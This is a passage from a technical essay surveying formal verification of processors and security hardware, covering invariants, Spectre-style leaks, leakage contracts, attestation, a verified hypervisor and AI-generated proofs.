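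*End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes applying this to eight of Arm's processors. To check addition, for example, the tool first lets arbitrary instructions fill the *pipeline*, the series of stages in which a processor handles several instructions at once, and then sends in an addition. A function written by the engineers extracts the register values a programmer would see just before and just after the addition takes effect. The destination register must then hold the sum of the values that were in the two source registers. Each class of instruction has its own check, so the checks can run in parallel on hundreds of computers.

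This simple check catches much more than faulty adders. In one processor that could start two instructions at once, an instruction sometimes took its input from the wrong place. This happened only when the instruction before it was conditional and the condition was false, and the shortest sequence that revealed the fault had five instructions in a particular alignment. A tester would have needed detailed knowledge of that processor to think of such a sequence, but the model checker found it by checking an ordinary property of a single instruction.

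The larger of the two Arm architectures has 1,280 instruction encodings and more than 2,500 pages of specification, so Arm's engineers generated the properties automatically from the official manuals. In *Verifying against the official ARM specification* (2016), Reid reports that the checks also exposed bugs in the specification.

None of this proves that the processors are correct, because a fault might appear only in a longer run than the tool examined. In *Finding Bugs versus Proving Absence of Bugs* (2016), Reid defends this approach by arguing that trying to prove a buggy design free of bugs wastes time, because dealing with the bugs distracts from the proof. That makes sense for a company with a product to ship, but the argument for provably safe hardware needs a proof that there are no bugs, because an attacker can run a program for trillions of clock cycles.

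### Why proofs need an invariant

Consider a 3-bit counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at each tick. Three bits can hold the numbers 0 to 7, and 6 + 2 wraps around to 0, so the counter goes 0, 2, 4, 6, 0 and so on. The specification is that it never reaches 5.

To prove this for runs of any length, one can try *induction*, the method behind the laser cutter's table. This means checking that the starting state satisfies the property and that every tick preserves it. The first check passes because the counter starts at 0. The second, called the inductive step, fails because a counter at 3 satisfies the property but reaches 5 one tick later. The real counter never reaches 3, but the inductive step has to cover every state that satisfies the property, including unreachable ones. "The value is not 5" is therefore not an invariant, even though it is always true of this counter.

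The solution is to prove a stronger statement, that the value is always even. This holds at 0. Adding 2 keeps an even number even, and so does wrapping around, which subtracts 8. The statement is therefore an invariant, and because 5 is odd, the counter never reaches 5.

A computer can also reach this result without recognising the pattern, by working backwards from 5. It rules out 3 because 3 leads to 5, then 1 because it leads to 3, then 7 because it leads to 1. Only 5 leads to 7, so the process stops, leaving the even numbers. Another approach, *k-induction*, assumes that the property has held for *k* states in a row and tries to prove that it holds in the next. This works here with *k* = 4, because the four states before a 5 would have to be 5, 7, 1 and 3, and the first of these already breaks the assumption. The tool also has to check the first four states of the real run, 0, 2, 4 and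 6.

Both methods work through every odd number the counter can hold. There are only four in a 3-bit counter but about 9 × 10^18 in a 64-bit counter, so neither method would finish on the larger one. The invariant "the last bit is 0" still takes one line to check.

Finding such a statement is the part of a proof that needs insight, from a person or a machine. Some model checkers look for one by generalising from a bad state. If the bad state is 3, which is 011 in binary, the tool tries ignoring some of the bits. Ignoring the first two leaves "the last bit is 1", and ruling out every state that fits this description leaves only the even numbers. In a real processor, the right generalisation may involve dozens of signals in different blocks, and the tool may not find it.

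The engineers who verified CHERIoT-Ibex, a small processor with built-in memory protection, found almost all their invariants by hand. They examined each failed induction, worked out why its starting state could never occur, and wrote the reason down as a new invariant to prove. Each pointer in this processor carries limits on the memory it may access, which a program can narrow but never widen. The processor stores these limits in compressed form, with precalculated corrections for unpacking them. Many proofs initially failed in states where the corrections were wrong, just as the counter's proof failed at 3. So the engineers proved block by block that the corrections are always right, assuming each block's inputs were good and showing that its outputs were too. The whole proof ran in about two minutes.

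Sometimes the failing state was reachable, and the bug was real. In one case, if a program jumped outside its permitted memory, the processor raised no error until the memory responded. An interrupt during that wait made the processor save the bad address without rechecking it, which could change the pointer's limits. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* reports around 30 bugs, four of which let a program gain access it should not have had. The design was still at an early stage, and ordinary testing would have found some of these bugs. The same team also found a fault in the memory protection of the original Ibex core, which engineers had already tested extensively.

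Intel's proof for the Core i7 needed an invariant with about 800 parts. It was this large mainly because the chip stops the clock in idle circuits to save power, so the proof can't rely on every block updating at every tick. Kaivola and colleagues described finding hardware invariants as "still something of a black art".

Software can now generate many simple properties. RTLPrecheck's *BOOM RISC-V Out-of-Order Core* (2026) describes a tool that generated 1,784 properties for an open-source processor and proved 1,732 of them, with no handwritten assertions, in 46 minutes. The tool also found a planted bug in 17 seconds; the bug froze the processor when two kinds of error recovery began in the same clock cycle. But the proved properties concern matters such as whether memory indexes stay in range, which is much less than showing that the processor executes RISC-V programs correctly.

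### Theorem proving against an instruction set

A model checker works on one circuit of a fixed size. In a *theorem prover*, such as Rocq, Isabelle or ACL2, a user can state a general theorem and supply the main steps of its proof, and the software checks those steps and fills in the routine parts.

For example, one can prove an adder correct at every width. Suppose the first *n* stages add two numbers *A* and *B* correctly. With *S* for the sum bits and *c* for the carry, this means *A* + *B* = *S* + 2^*n* *c*. The next stage takes one more bit from each number, *a* and *b*, along with the carry, and produces a sum bit *s* and a new carry *c′*, so *a* + *b* + *c* = *s* + 2*c′*. Multiplying the second equation by 2^*n* and adding it to the first cancels the old carry:

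(*A* + 2^*n* *a*) + (*B* + 2^*n* *b*) = (*S* + 2^*n* *s*) + 2^(*n*+1) *c′*

So *n* + 1 stages also add correctly, and by induction so does an adder of any width. A model checker would need a separate run for each width.

A proof that a processor is correct starts with a function that maps the hardware's state to what a programmer can see, mainly the registers and the address of the next instruction. The proof then shows that this visible state matches the instruction set's specification at the start, and that it changes exactly as the specification requires whenever the hardware completes an instruction. By induction, the two match after any number of instructions. The function is hard to define because a pipeline contains several half-finished instructions, and only some of their results should already be visible to the programmer. The proof also has to show that instructions keep completing,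 because a processor that freezes can still meet the first two conditions.

The usual reference for RISC-V is a model written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. RISC-V's governing body adopted this model as its official one in 2020. Sail can produce definitions for several theorem provers, and the CHERIoT-Ibex project added a prototype translator from Sail to SystemVerilog so that model checkers could use the same specification.

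Researchers do not all use the same instruction-set model. *Flexible Instruction-Set Semantics via Type Classes* (2021) presents a separate model of RISC-V. A proof that it agrees with Sail's model was postponed because Sail's output for one theorem prover was "unusably verbose". *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) presents another model that closely follows Sail's, but it also leaves the proof of agreement for later. Even the CHERIoT-Ibex engineers had to modify the Sail specification, and they acknowledge that their theorem is about their own version. A software proof and a processor proof can be combined only if they use the same model of the instruction set, or if someone proves that their two models agree.

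Many commercial processors also break complicated instructions into small internal programs called microcode, which need proofs of their own. *Microcode Verification* describes such proofs in ACL2, partly connected to proofs about the hardware underneath. The formal model can also run as a simulator, at about 250,000 microinstructions a second, so engineers can test it as well as reason about it.

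### How much of a real processor has a proof

Intel took the unusual step of relying mainly on proof instead of testing to check one large component of the Core i7, the execution cluster. Its engineers mostly used *symbolic simulation*, in which the simulated wires carry formulas instead of 0s and 1s. If the inputs to an AND gate are the variables *a* and *b*, its output is the formula "*a* AND *b*", so one run covers all four combinations of inputs. Most operations could be verified directly, but multiplication had to be split into stages, and division needed an argument that followed the algorithm step by step.

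The work covered more than 2,700 microinstructions and took about twenty person-years, roughly what a testing team would have needed. Three bugs still reached the first chips, the fewest for any major component of the processor. One escaped because the specification was incomplete, and another because the engineers hadn't finished the relevant proof. The third came from an error in the agreed protocol for communicating with the memory system, which the circuit followed correctly. These results are good evidence that proof can compete with testing, though the team had years of earlier proofs to reuse.

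Intel also used simulation to check the proofs' assumptions about the rest of the chip. The engineers turned every such assumption into a small monitor and ran the monitors during full-chip simulations. This exposed many assumptions that were wrong or too restrictive.

The table compares four projects.

| Work | Design | What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaivola and colleagues | Execution cluster of Intel's Core i7 | Results, control logic and stored state for over 2,700 microinstructions | Memory, caches and the rest of the core |
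| Reid and colleagues | Eight Arm processors | Almost all instructions, in runs up to a fixed length | Longer runs, error handling, instruction fetch and memory management |
| *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* | Small core with a three-stage pipeline | The same memory requests as the specification, in runs of any length | Multiplication and division, debug mode and memory bus errors |
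| Erbsen and colleagues | Small RISC-V core controlling a lightbulb | One theorem from the application down to the processor | Everything below the processor description |

The most complete proofs are about the smallest machines, but even these have limits. The CHERIoT-Ibex proof assumes that memory always responds within ten clock ticks, and it omits division, where a bug once cost Intel $475 million. It also does not cover how long instructions take, and other researchers found that the processor's timing could leak secrets.

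### State explosion and what simulation still covers

Combining blocks multiplies their numbers of states. Two controllers with 1,000 states each have up to a million joint states, and ten of them have up to 10^30. Memory has even more states. The 31 general-purpose registers of a 64-bit RISC-V core hold 1,984 bits, so they have about 10^597 possible states, and the number for a 32-kilobyte cache has almost 79,000 digits. Computer scientists call this growth *state explosion*. Symbolic methods avoid listing the states, but their formulas can become unmanageably large instead, and multiplication is a well-known example.

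Engineers respond by shrinking the problem. For a processor's cache of decoded instructions, *Formal Verification of Macro-op Cache for Arm Cortex-A77, and its Successor CPU* lists tracking only some parts of the cache, reducing the number and size of instructions, and replacing unneeded blocks with "black boxes". A proof that allows a black box to output anything still holds for the real block, but if the tool examines only part of a cache, someone has to argue that the rest behaves the same way.

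Whole chips remain too large to prove correct, so companies simulate them and then test the first samples. In Siemens' industry survey, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that their first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. The figure was usually 30 to 33% between 2010 and 2020, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, but recruitment for the survey has since changed, so the long-term comparison is uncertain. Firmware, power and timing problems can also force a redesign, so these failures do not show that the proofs were wrong. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points out that a product can fail even when each block is correct and the formal properties pass.

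Memory ordering is hard to verify even when each core works correctly on its own. Suppose one core writes a message and then sets a flag, while another waits for the flag and then reads the message. On RISC-V, the second core may see the flag and still read the old message, unless the program includes instructions that force the order. The instruction set permits some reorderings and forbids others, and a proof has to cover every possible interleaving. Four cores running ten instructions each have about 5 × 10^21 possible interleavings, even if each core keeps its own instructions in order. Intel's Core i7 proof left out memory and caches. Engineers mostly check ordering by running test programs in simulation and on finished chips.

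Lee and Kang (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor...*, give the first proof that several RISC-V cores sharing memory follow the instruction set's ordering rules even though each core executes instructions out of order. They first prove that each core behaves like a simpler one that handles one instruction at a time. Then they prove that several of these simpler cores, connected to shared memory, do only what the instruction set allows. This confines the most complicated reasoning to a single core. AI agents wrote much of the proof, and Rocq checked it.

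Analogue blocks, such as clock generators and voltage regulators, don't fit these methods well, because their voltages vary continuously instead of switching between 0 and 1. Designers usually simulate these blocks under selected conditions. Digital circuits can also fail for analogue reasons. Some early Intel 386 processors got 32-bit multiplications wrong at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed, because the layout left too little electrical margin. A proof about the multiplier's logic would not have caught this fault.

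## Proving that a chip keeps secrets and separates its users

A processor can compute every result correctly and still leak a cryptographic key. An instruction set defines the results a program must get, but not how long it may take to get them. Proofs of functional correctness therefore compare the hardware with the instruction set only at the clock ticks when an instruction completes, and they would still hold if the time between those ticks revealed the key. Lee and Kang's theorem about out-of-order cores, for example, holds for programs of any length, but it covers only the values the cores compute, not their timing.

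### Correct results, leaked secrets

The Spectre and Meltdown attacks made this gap famous. Spectre exploits a processor that runs ahead of a check. Suppose a program checks that an index is within array *A*, reads *y* = *A*[index], and then reads *B*[*y*]. An attacker supplies an index far beyond the end of *A*. While the processor waits for the array's length to arrive from memory, it predicts that the check will pass, loads a secret byte *y* and uses it to choose which part of *B* to load. When the check fails, the processor discards both results, leaving the registers and memory exactly as the instruction set requires. But the cache, a small fast memory, still holds the part of *B* that the second load fetched. If the entries of *B* are far enough apart, the attacker can find *y* by timing a read of each entry and seeing which is fast.

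*Spectre Attacks* (2018) reports using such instructions to read a victim program's entire memory, and the attack also worked from JavaScript on a web page. Meltdown used the same effect against a different check, the one that stops ordinary programs from reading the operating system's memory. On affected processors, a program could briefly compute with data from that memory before the check stopped it.

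Blocking known leaks one at a time has not worked well. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Intel responded to one attack by emptying the innermost cache whenever the processor switched tasks. Later attacks took the data from small buffers that this did not empty. A proof needs a property that rules out leaks without listing the places where they might occur.

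### A property of two runs

*Noninterference* is the property that changing a secret changes nothing an outsider can observe. Let *P* stand for everything public, including the program and any input the attacker chooses, and let *s* be the secret. Let *O*(*P*, *s*) be the tick-by-tick record of what the attacker observes. The design has noninterference if, for every *P* and every two secrets *s* and *s′*,

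*O*(*P*, *s*) = *O*(*P*, *s′*)

The definition doesn't mention caches or predictions, so it covers leaks that nobody has thought of, as long as *O* includes everything the attacker can see. It differs from the properties in the previous section because a single run can't violate it. For example, a refusal after three ticks reveals something about the secret only if another secret would have led to a refusal after two.

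Suppose an electronic lock stores an 8-digit code. It compares a guess with the code one digit per clock tick and rejects the guess at the first wrong digit. The lock is functionally correct, since it accepts the right code and rejects the other 99,999,999. An attacker who sees only whether each guess is accepted may need 10^8 guesses, but one who can also count ticks needs at most 80. This attacker tries 00000000, 10000000, 20000000 and so on until the lock takes more than one tick to respond, which shows that the first digit is right. The attacker then keeps that digit and moves on to the next, using at most ten guesses for each of the eight digits.

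A lock cannot satisfy strict noninterference, because it has to reveal whether a guess was right. The specification should allow it to reveal that and nothing else. If a guess would get the same answer under two different secret codes, the answer must arrive at the same clock tick under both.

A model checker examines one circuit at a time, so engineers join two copies of the lock into a single circuit. Both copies receive the same guess, but their stored codes can be anything. The engineers tell the model checker to assume that both copies give the same answer, and ask whether one can finish before the other. This lock allows it. With the guess 11111111 and the codes 21111111 and 12111111, both copies refuse, but the first refuses after one tick and the second after two.

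The lock can be repaired by making it check all eight digits every time. The new lock has a counter for its position in the code and a mismatch bit, which becomes 1 at the first wrong digit and stays 1. It answers only when the counter reaches 8. The invariant is that the two copies' counters are equal. Both start at 0 and go up by 1 at every tick, whatever the digits are. The finishing time depends only on the counter, so the copies always finish together. The mismatch bits can differ, but they don't affect anything the attacker sees before the answer. This argument covers all 10^24 combinations of a guess and two codes. It fails for the original lock because one copy can stop at a wrong digit while the other goes on.

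Even with this proof, an attacker can try every code in about 28 hours at a thousand guesses a second, so the lock also needs a limit on attempts, which is an ordinary functional requirement. The proof also does not cover an attacker who measures the lock's power use, because *O* contains only ticks and answers.

### Leakage contracts

Hardware alone cannot provide noninterference for every program. A program that waits one second when a secret bit is 0 and a hundred seconds when it is 1 leaks the bit on any processor. A *hardware-software leakage contract* divides the responsibility between hardware and software by listing what each instruction may reveal. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) sets out the theory.

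The contract behind most cryptographic code lets a processor reveal which way each branch goes, which memory addresses the program uses, and the inputs to instructions whose duration varies. Programmers must keep secrets out of all three, a discipline called *constant-time programming*. Hardware designers must make sure that nothing else leaks. Let *C*(*P*, *s*) be the list of everything the contract allows to leak when the program runs one instruction at a time. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every *P*, *s* and *s′*,

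if *C*(*P*, *s*) = *C*(*P*, *s′*), then *O*(*P*, *s*) = *O*(*P*, *s′*)

The lock's specification has the same form, with the answer in place of *C*. If someone also proves that a particular program's *C* is the same for every secret, the two proofs together establish noninterference for that program on that processor.

Under the contract, the fault in Spectre lies with the processor. When the program with the array check runs one instruction at a time, it loads nothing if the index is out of range. *C* is therefore the same whatever the secret byte is, and the program keeps its side of the contract. The processor breaks the contract because the final state of the cache still depends on that byte.

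Software proofs often rely on contracts that nobody has checked against the hardware. Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, in *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, give the example of HACL*, a verified cryptographic library whose proofs assume that multiplication doesn't leak its inputs. On Arm's Cortex-M3 processor, the time a multiplication takes depends on the numbers, so the library could leak a key there. Arm and Intel now promise that certain instructions take the same time for all data when software turns on a special mode. According to Reineke, these promises don't rule out timing differences caused by speculative execution, and nobody has yet written them as a precise contract.

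### Checking contracts on real designs

*Unique program execution checking* (UPEC) was an early way to look for such leaks in RTL. As *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) explains, it starts with two copies of a chip in the same state except for the confidential data. The shared state can be anything, so it covers every possible history of the chip. The tool then checks that no difference can spread from the confidential data to the attacker's program. The proof only has to examine a few clock ticks to cover runs of any length, but experts have to supply invariants to exclude unreachable states, as in other proofs by induction.

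*Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (2018) applied the method to RocketChip, an open-source RISC-V processor, and to modified versions of it. The method caught all the vulnerabilities in the modified versions and found that the original's memory-protection unit violated the instruction-set specification. A later extension, in *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023), looks for instructions whose timing depends on their data. On BOOM, a larger open-source core that executes instructions out of order, these included branches, divisions and square roots.

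LeaVe, a tool that Wang, Mohr and colleagues present in *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (2023), finds most of the invariants itself. It first guesses that every register and wire holds the same value in both copies. It then looks for a counterexample, deletes the guesses that fail, and repeats until the remaining ones hold at every tick. In the lock, it would keep "the counters are equal" and delete "the mismatch bits are equal". If the remaining statements imply that the attacker sees the same thing in both copies, the processor satisfies the contract.

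For each processor, Wang and colleagues looked for the contract with the least leakage that they could prove. The contract for Sodor, a small teaching processor, had to reveal branch outcomes. Sodor always predicts that a branch will not be taken and loses time when it is wrong, so a branch's timing reveals whether the two registers it compares are equal, even if both outcomes lead to the next instruction. Ibex, a production-quality core, takes 1 tick to divide by zero and 37 ticks for any other division. It also makes two memory accesses instead of one when an address is not aligned with a word boundary. The contract tells programmers about these behaviours, which are harmless if programmers know about them.

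The proofs assume that no interrupts or exceptions occur and that the processor is functionally correct. Checking functional correctness is deliberately left to other tools that can do it.

Tan and colleagues wanted to check contracts on out-of-order processors. The obvious method uses four machines: two simple ones that run one instruction at a time, to compute *C*, and two copies of the real processor, to compute *O*. They removed the simple pair by reading *C* from the instructions that the real processors complete, which again assumes that those processors are functionally correct. The four-machine version couldn't finish a proof for any of the secure designs in seven days. The new version proved a small out-of-order core secure in about two and a half hours.

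| Work | Design | Running time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | DarkRISCV, with two or three pipeline stages | 7 or 11 minutes | Timing depends only on which instructions run |
| Wang and colleagues | Sodor, with two stages | 98 minutes | Branch outcomes also leak |
| Wang and colleagues | Three versions of Ibex | 22 to 25 hours each | Branch outcomes and zero divisors leak, as do alignment or addresses, and in one version the numbers being multiplied |
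| Tan and colleagues | Small out-of-order core with a Spectre defence | Up to 2.5 hours | Proof that it satisfies the contract |
| Tan and colleagues | BOOM | 37 minutes to 8.7 hours per attack | Several attacks, but no proof |

On BOOM, the tool first found a leak through misaligned addresses. The processor loaded a secret from a misaligned address and used it to choose another address before raising an error. Earlier work with UPEC had not reported this leak because UPEC's user has to list the causes of speculative execution, and had listed only mispredicted branches. Tan and colleagues then excluded the attack and searched again, finding one leak through illegal memory accesses and another through mispredicted branches. After they excluded those too, the search ran for 24 hours without finding an attack or a proof.

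The obstacle is that proof time grows exponentially with the number of instructions a processor can have in progress at once. The small core that Tan and colleagues proved secure can hold four, while real out-of-order processors usually hold more than a hundred. Reineke thinks that even manufacturers, who have full access to their own commercial designs, probably can't apply today's methods to them.

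*Granite* uses Rocq to prove correctness and secrecy together for a four-stage processor with branch prediction and interrupts. Interrupts make this harder because an instruction set usually lets the processor choose when to respond to one. A processor that responded immediately only when some secret bit was 1 would comply with the instruction set but reveal the bit. The specification therefore requires every such choice to depend only on public information.

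The first version of the contract wrongly omitted writes to two interrupt-control registers from its list of possible leaks. One of these registers holds the address the processor jumps to when an interrupt arrives, so a secret written there affects which instructions run next. The proof could not be finished until the contract included these writes. Earlier software proofs for RISC-V had missed the same leak because it cannot be detected from the software alone.

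A program analyser, itself proved correct, then showed in under a second that a compiled version of the Salsa20 cipher never puts secrets where the contract lets them leak. With this result and the processor proof combined, the contract no longer has to be trusted. The memory model still does, and in that model the response time can depend on the address but not on the data.

### How a machine identifies its software

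A proof about a program is of little use to someone renting a distant computer unless they can tell that the computer is running that program. A *root of trust* is a small chip or block that holds keys and checks the rest of a machine before it runs. *Remote attestation* is a signed statement by a device about its hardware and software. A typical scheme works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
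2. When the machine starts, it runs a short program from permanent memory. This program computes a *hash* of the next program, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the program changes. It also checks that the next program has a valid signature, records the hash and starts it.
3. Each program does the same for the one after it. The chip combines the hashes in a register by the rule *new value* = *H*(*old value*, *hash of the program*), where *H* is the hash function. Software can add to this record but cannot erase it without restarting the machine.
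4. A distant user sends the machine a new random number.
5. The root of trust signs the random number together with the value in the register.
6. The user checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, and compares the register's value with an allowlist of acceptable ones.

The random number prevents a dishonest host from replaying an old statement made before someone changed the software. Phones also use the first steps. Samsung's *Hardware-Backed Security* describes a first program in read-only memory that measures and verifies the rest of the startup sequence.

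The signature proves only that someone with the key signed those values. To conclude that a particular program is running, the user must also assume that the key never left the chip, that the startup code is correct and that the manufacturer certified only genuine chips. An attacker with physical access may be able to extract the key, and proposals to enforce rules on AI chips through attestation depend on preventing that.

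Attestation also identifies software without showing that it is safe. If an attacker takes over a flawed program after it starts, the recorded hash stays the same. Nor does the hash reveal anything harmful that got into the program during the build. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a Trail of Bits guide to Amazon's locked-down virtual machines, therefore advises developers to minimise the parties they implicitly trust when building one. Attestation complements proof by showing that the machine loaded the program that was proved sound.

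### Verified security modules

Attestation depends on a device that signs messages without revealing its key. *Hardware security modules* are single-purpose devices for this kind of work, and they are simple enough for a proof that runs from the specification down to the RTL. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, by Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, presents Knox, a framework for such proofs that does not use a leakage contract.

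The proof compares the device with an imitation that has no access to the secret. The imitation receives the specification's answer to each command and, using only these answers, must reproduce every signal on the device's output wires at every tick. If it can, the signals contain no information beyond the permitted answers. For the lock, the imitation would get only "accept" or "refuse". It could reproduce the repaired lock's signals by waiting eight ticks before answering, but not the original's, because their timing depends on how many digits were right, which "refuse" doesn't reveal.

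Knox compared the whole device with its specification in one step, which was impractical for devices that use public-key cryptography. Its successor, Parfait, divides the comparison into five levels, from the specification through two programming languages and assembly code to the circuit. Athalye and colleagues used it to verify two applications, a certificate signer and a password hasher, on each of two processors. On the Ibex processor, the signer has 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of Verilog, and its specification has about 40 lines. The hardware proof took 80 hours to run, and porting it to the second processor took a developer two hours.

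Part of the signer works like the repaired lock. Signing can fail for several reasons, but the specification gives the same error for all of them, so the time taken must not reveal which one occurred. The software therefore computes a signature every time and blanks it out if any check failed. The signer produces 1.1 signatures a second, against about 13 for two commercial modules, mostly because the verified compiler generates slow code and less because of the measures against leaks.

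The proof assumes an attacker who controls every input wire and reads every output wire at every clock tick, but cannot measure power, temperature or radiation. Arguments on paper, which no program has checked, connect the proofs at different levels. The engineers also made small changes to Ibex, including replacing its multiplier, a component whose timing can leak secrets.

Ibex is the processor in OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust. Parfait's proof covers a small system that the researchers built around Ibex, but not OpenTitan's startup code, key storage or other circuits. OpenTitan's own engineers use formal tools on individual blocks at RTL. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia designed Caliptra, another open-source root of trust, to be built into data-centre chips. Its published design also includes formal properties for several cryptographic blocks. Proofs of individual blocks assume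 that the rest of the chip uses them properly. For example, they can show that a circuit computes a hash correctly, but not that the startup sequence hashes the right program.

### Keeping cloud customers apart

Cloud companies run several customers' virtual machines on one computer and use a program called a *hypervisor* to keep them apart. Most proofs of this separation cover software or firmware and assume the hardware works correctly. For instance, *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports a proof that, under seL4's usual assumptions, the seL4 kernel on 64-bit Arm processors prevents applications from learning information without permission.

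Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture is meant to protect a customer even from the hypervisor. The hardware sets aside memory that the hypervisor cannot read, and a small piece of firmware controls which virtual machine gets which part of it. In 2022 researchers at Columbia University and Arm proved an early version of this firmware correct and secure, even when several cores run it at once. They assumed that the hardware enforces the separation as Arm's model describes.

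Amazon Web Services (AWS) has put such a proof into commercial use. Its Nitro Isolation Engine is a small program that runs beneath the main hypervisor. Saidi announced in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine is available on all AWS machines with the company's Graviton5 processor. Mulligan (2025) explains in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that it controls the tables that translate each virtual machine's memory addresses into physical ones. The rest of the hypervisor can change these tables only through the engine and cannot reach customers' data directly.

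AWS's engineers proved that the engine's code meets its specification and never crashes. They also proved that an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private state of the others unchanged, a property that can be checked one run at a time. Proving confidentiality requires comparing two runs, as it did for the lock. If two states differ only in one customer's private data, they must still look the same to an observer after each operation, except for what that customer's machine is allowed to reveal.

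The models and proofs had about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and about 330,000 when Chong, Dockins and colleagues presented the work in 2026. They cover creating, running and shutting down virtual machines, but not yet managing plug-in devices or handling virtual interrupts. Saidi calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", which is a generous description because the proof covers the most important operations of one component. The proof also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct.

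A processor vulnerable to Spectre can be correct in that sense, so AWS deals with timing leaks separately. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, different customers' virtual machines never share the two innermost levels of cache or run threads on the same group of cores. This removes the shared parts that many of these attacks need, but it doesn't prove that nothing leaks. Main memory can also leak information, because its response time depends on earlier accesses.

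## Proofs written by AI and the problem of the specification

Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme needs a great many proofs, so it depends on AI making them much easier to produce. The usual example of how much work proofs took before AI is seL4, the operating-system kernel that Klein and colleagues verified in 2009. The kernel had only 8,700 lines of C, but the proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script. That is 23 lines of proof and roughly four hours of expert work for each line of C. Part of the effort went into tools that other projects could reuse, and Klein and colleagues thought a second kernel of the same kind would need about six person-years, which is still more than an hour per line. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that even engineers working on medical devices and aircraft rarely used such methods, because the proofs were so laborious and required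 PhD-level training.

### Proofs about compiled programs

In 2025, AI could help with this work but not take it over. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, completed many complex proof steps by itself but still needed an expert as its "project manager". In a November 2025 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that AI systems asked to produce formally verified code succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically, but only 27% of the time in Lean, where the author must supply more of the steps.

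A year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a much larger project with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All were already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. A fuzz test is a short program that passes an input to a library to check for crashes. The project converted these tests into specifications automatically. Claude then had to prove that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes (the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits), the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

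The proofs cover 239 fuzz tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and code that no test calls remains unproved. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of Rocq in total, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Most of these theorems are much weaker than seL4's, because a library that returned nonsense without crashing would satisfy them. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists some stronger ones, which prove that decoding encoded data returns the original and that a program agrees with a reference version.

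Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof of xv6 is a better comparison with seL4. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and they took 102 days to get from the initial idea to the finished theorem. Even if both worked on nothing else, that is about 15 minutes of human work per line, a sixteenth of the figure for seL4. This comparison leaves out the cost of the AI agents, but it also understates the progress, because the seL4 team designed its kernel with proof in mind, whereas xv6 was written for students.

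The xv6 proof has 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel, which is ten times seL4's ratio. Nobody has to read the proof, because Rocq checks it. The researchers supplied the overall plan, the layers of abstraction and many of the specifications, and their prompts to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The theorem does not establish noninterference, so it does not rule out one process gaining access to another's secret data.

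All of these proofs assume that the hardware works. Anthropic's theorems are about a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, while most computers that use the libraries have x86 or Arm processors and therefore run different compiled code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering a whole Linux program on x86, whose instruction set is harder to model. The xv6 theorem assumes that each core's writes to memory take effect in order, but RISC-V also allows chips that reorder writes, and the theorem would not apply to them. The assumptions also had to be corrected. Besides the error in the official RISC-V model, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found one in the software that translates that model into Lean.

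### Proofs about circuits

Fewer of the 2026 results concern hardware itself. Hickey used consumer AI subscriptions to go from an empty repository to a submitted chip layout in five weeks. No person wrote any of the RTL or reviewed any of the proofs. But Hickey is a specialist in formal methods, and Lean checked only part of the design, partly because nobody had published a general tool for importing Verilog into Lean.

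One attempt at such a tool is Rtl2lean, which turns a circuit into a Lean function that takes the current state and inputs and returns the next state. Lyu, Dong and colleagues (*Rtl2lean*, 2026) applied it to six small designs, including a keyboard controller and a data queue, and Lean accepted all 403 of the resulting theorems. This is weak evidence about AI because fixed templates generated the proofs, in 0.65 seconds, without calling the language model that the system includes for suggesting intermediate steps. Only 45 of the theorems were about what the circuits are for, and the others were supporting facts.

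*QiMeng-TheoremV* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harder test, in which AI agents had to prove that existing circuits match independently written reference models for all inputs and any number of clock ticks. Earlier tools of this kind, such as *CircuitProver* (2026), mostly dealt with local properties or smaller blocks.

A circuit can be hard to check against its reference because the two may compute the same answer in quite different ways. One of the circuits divides in base 4, as the Pentium did. It produces two digits at a time and stores the remainder as two numbers that have yet to be added together. The reference, a C program called SoftFloat, does one large integer division, so it has no intermediate states to compare with the circuit's.

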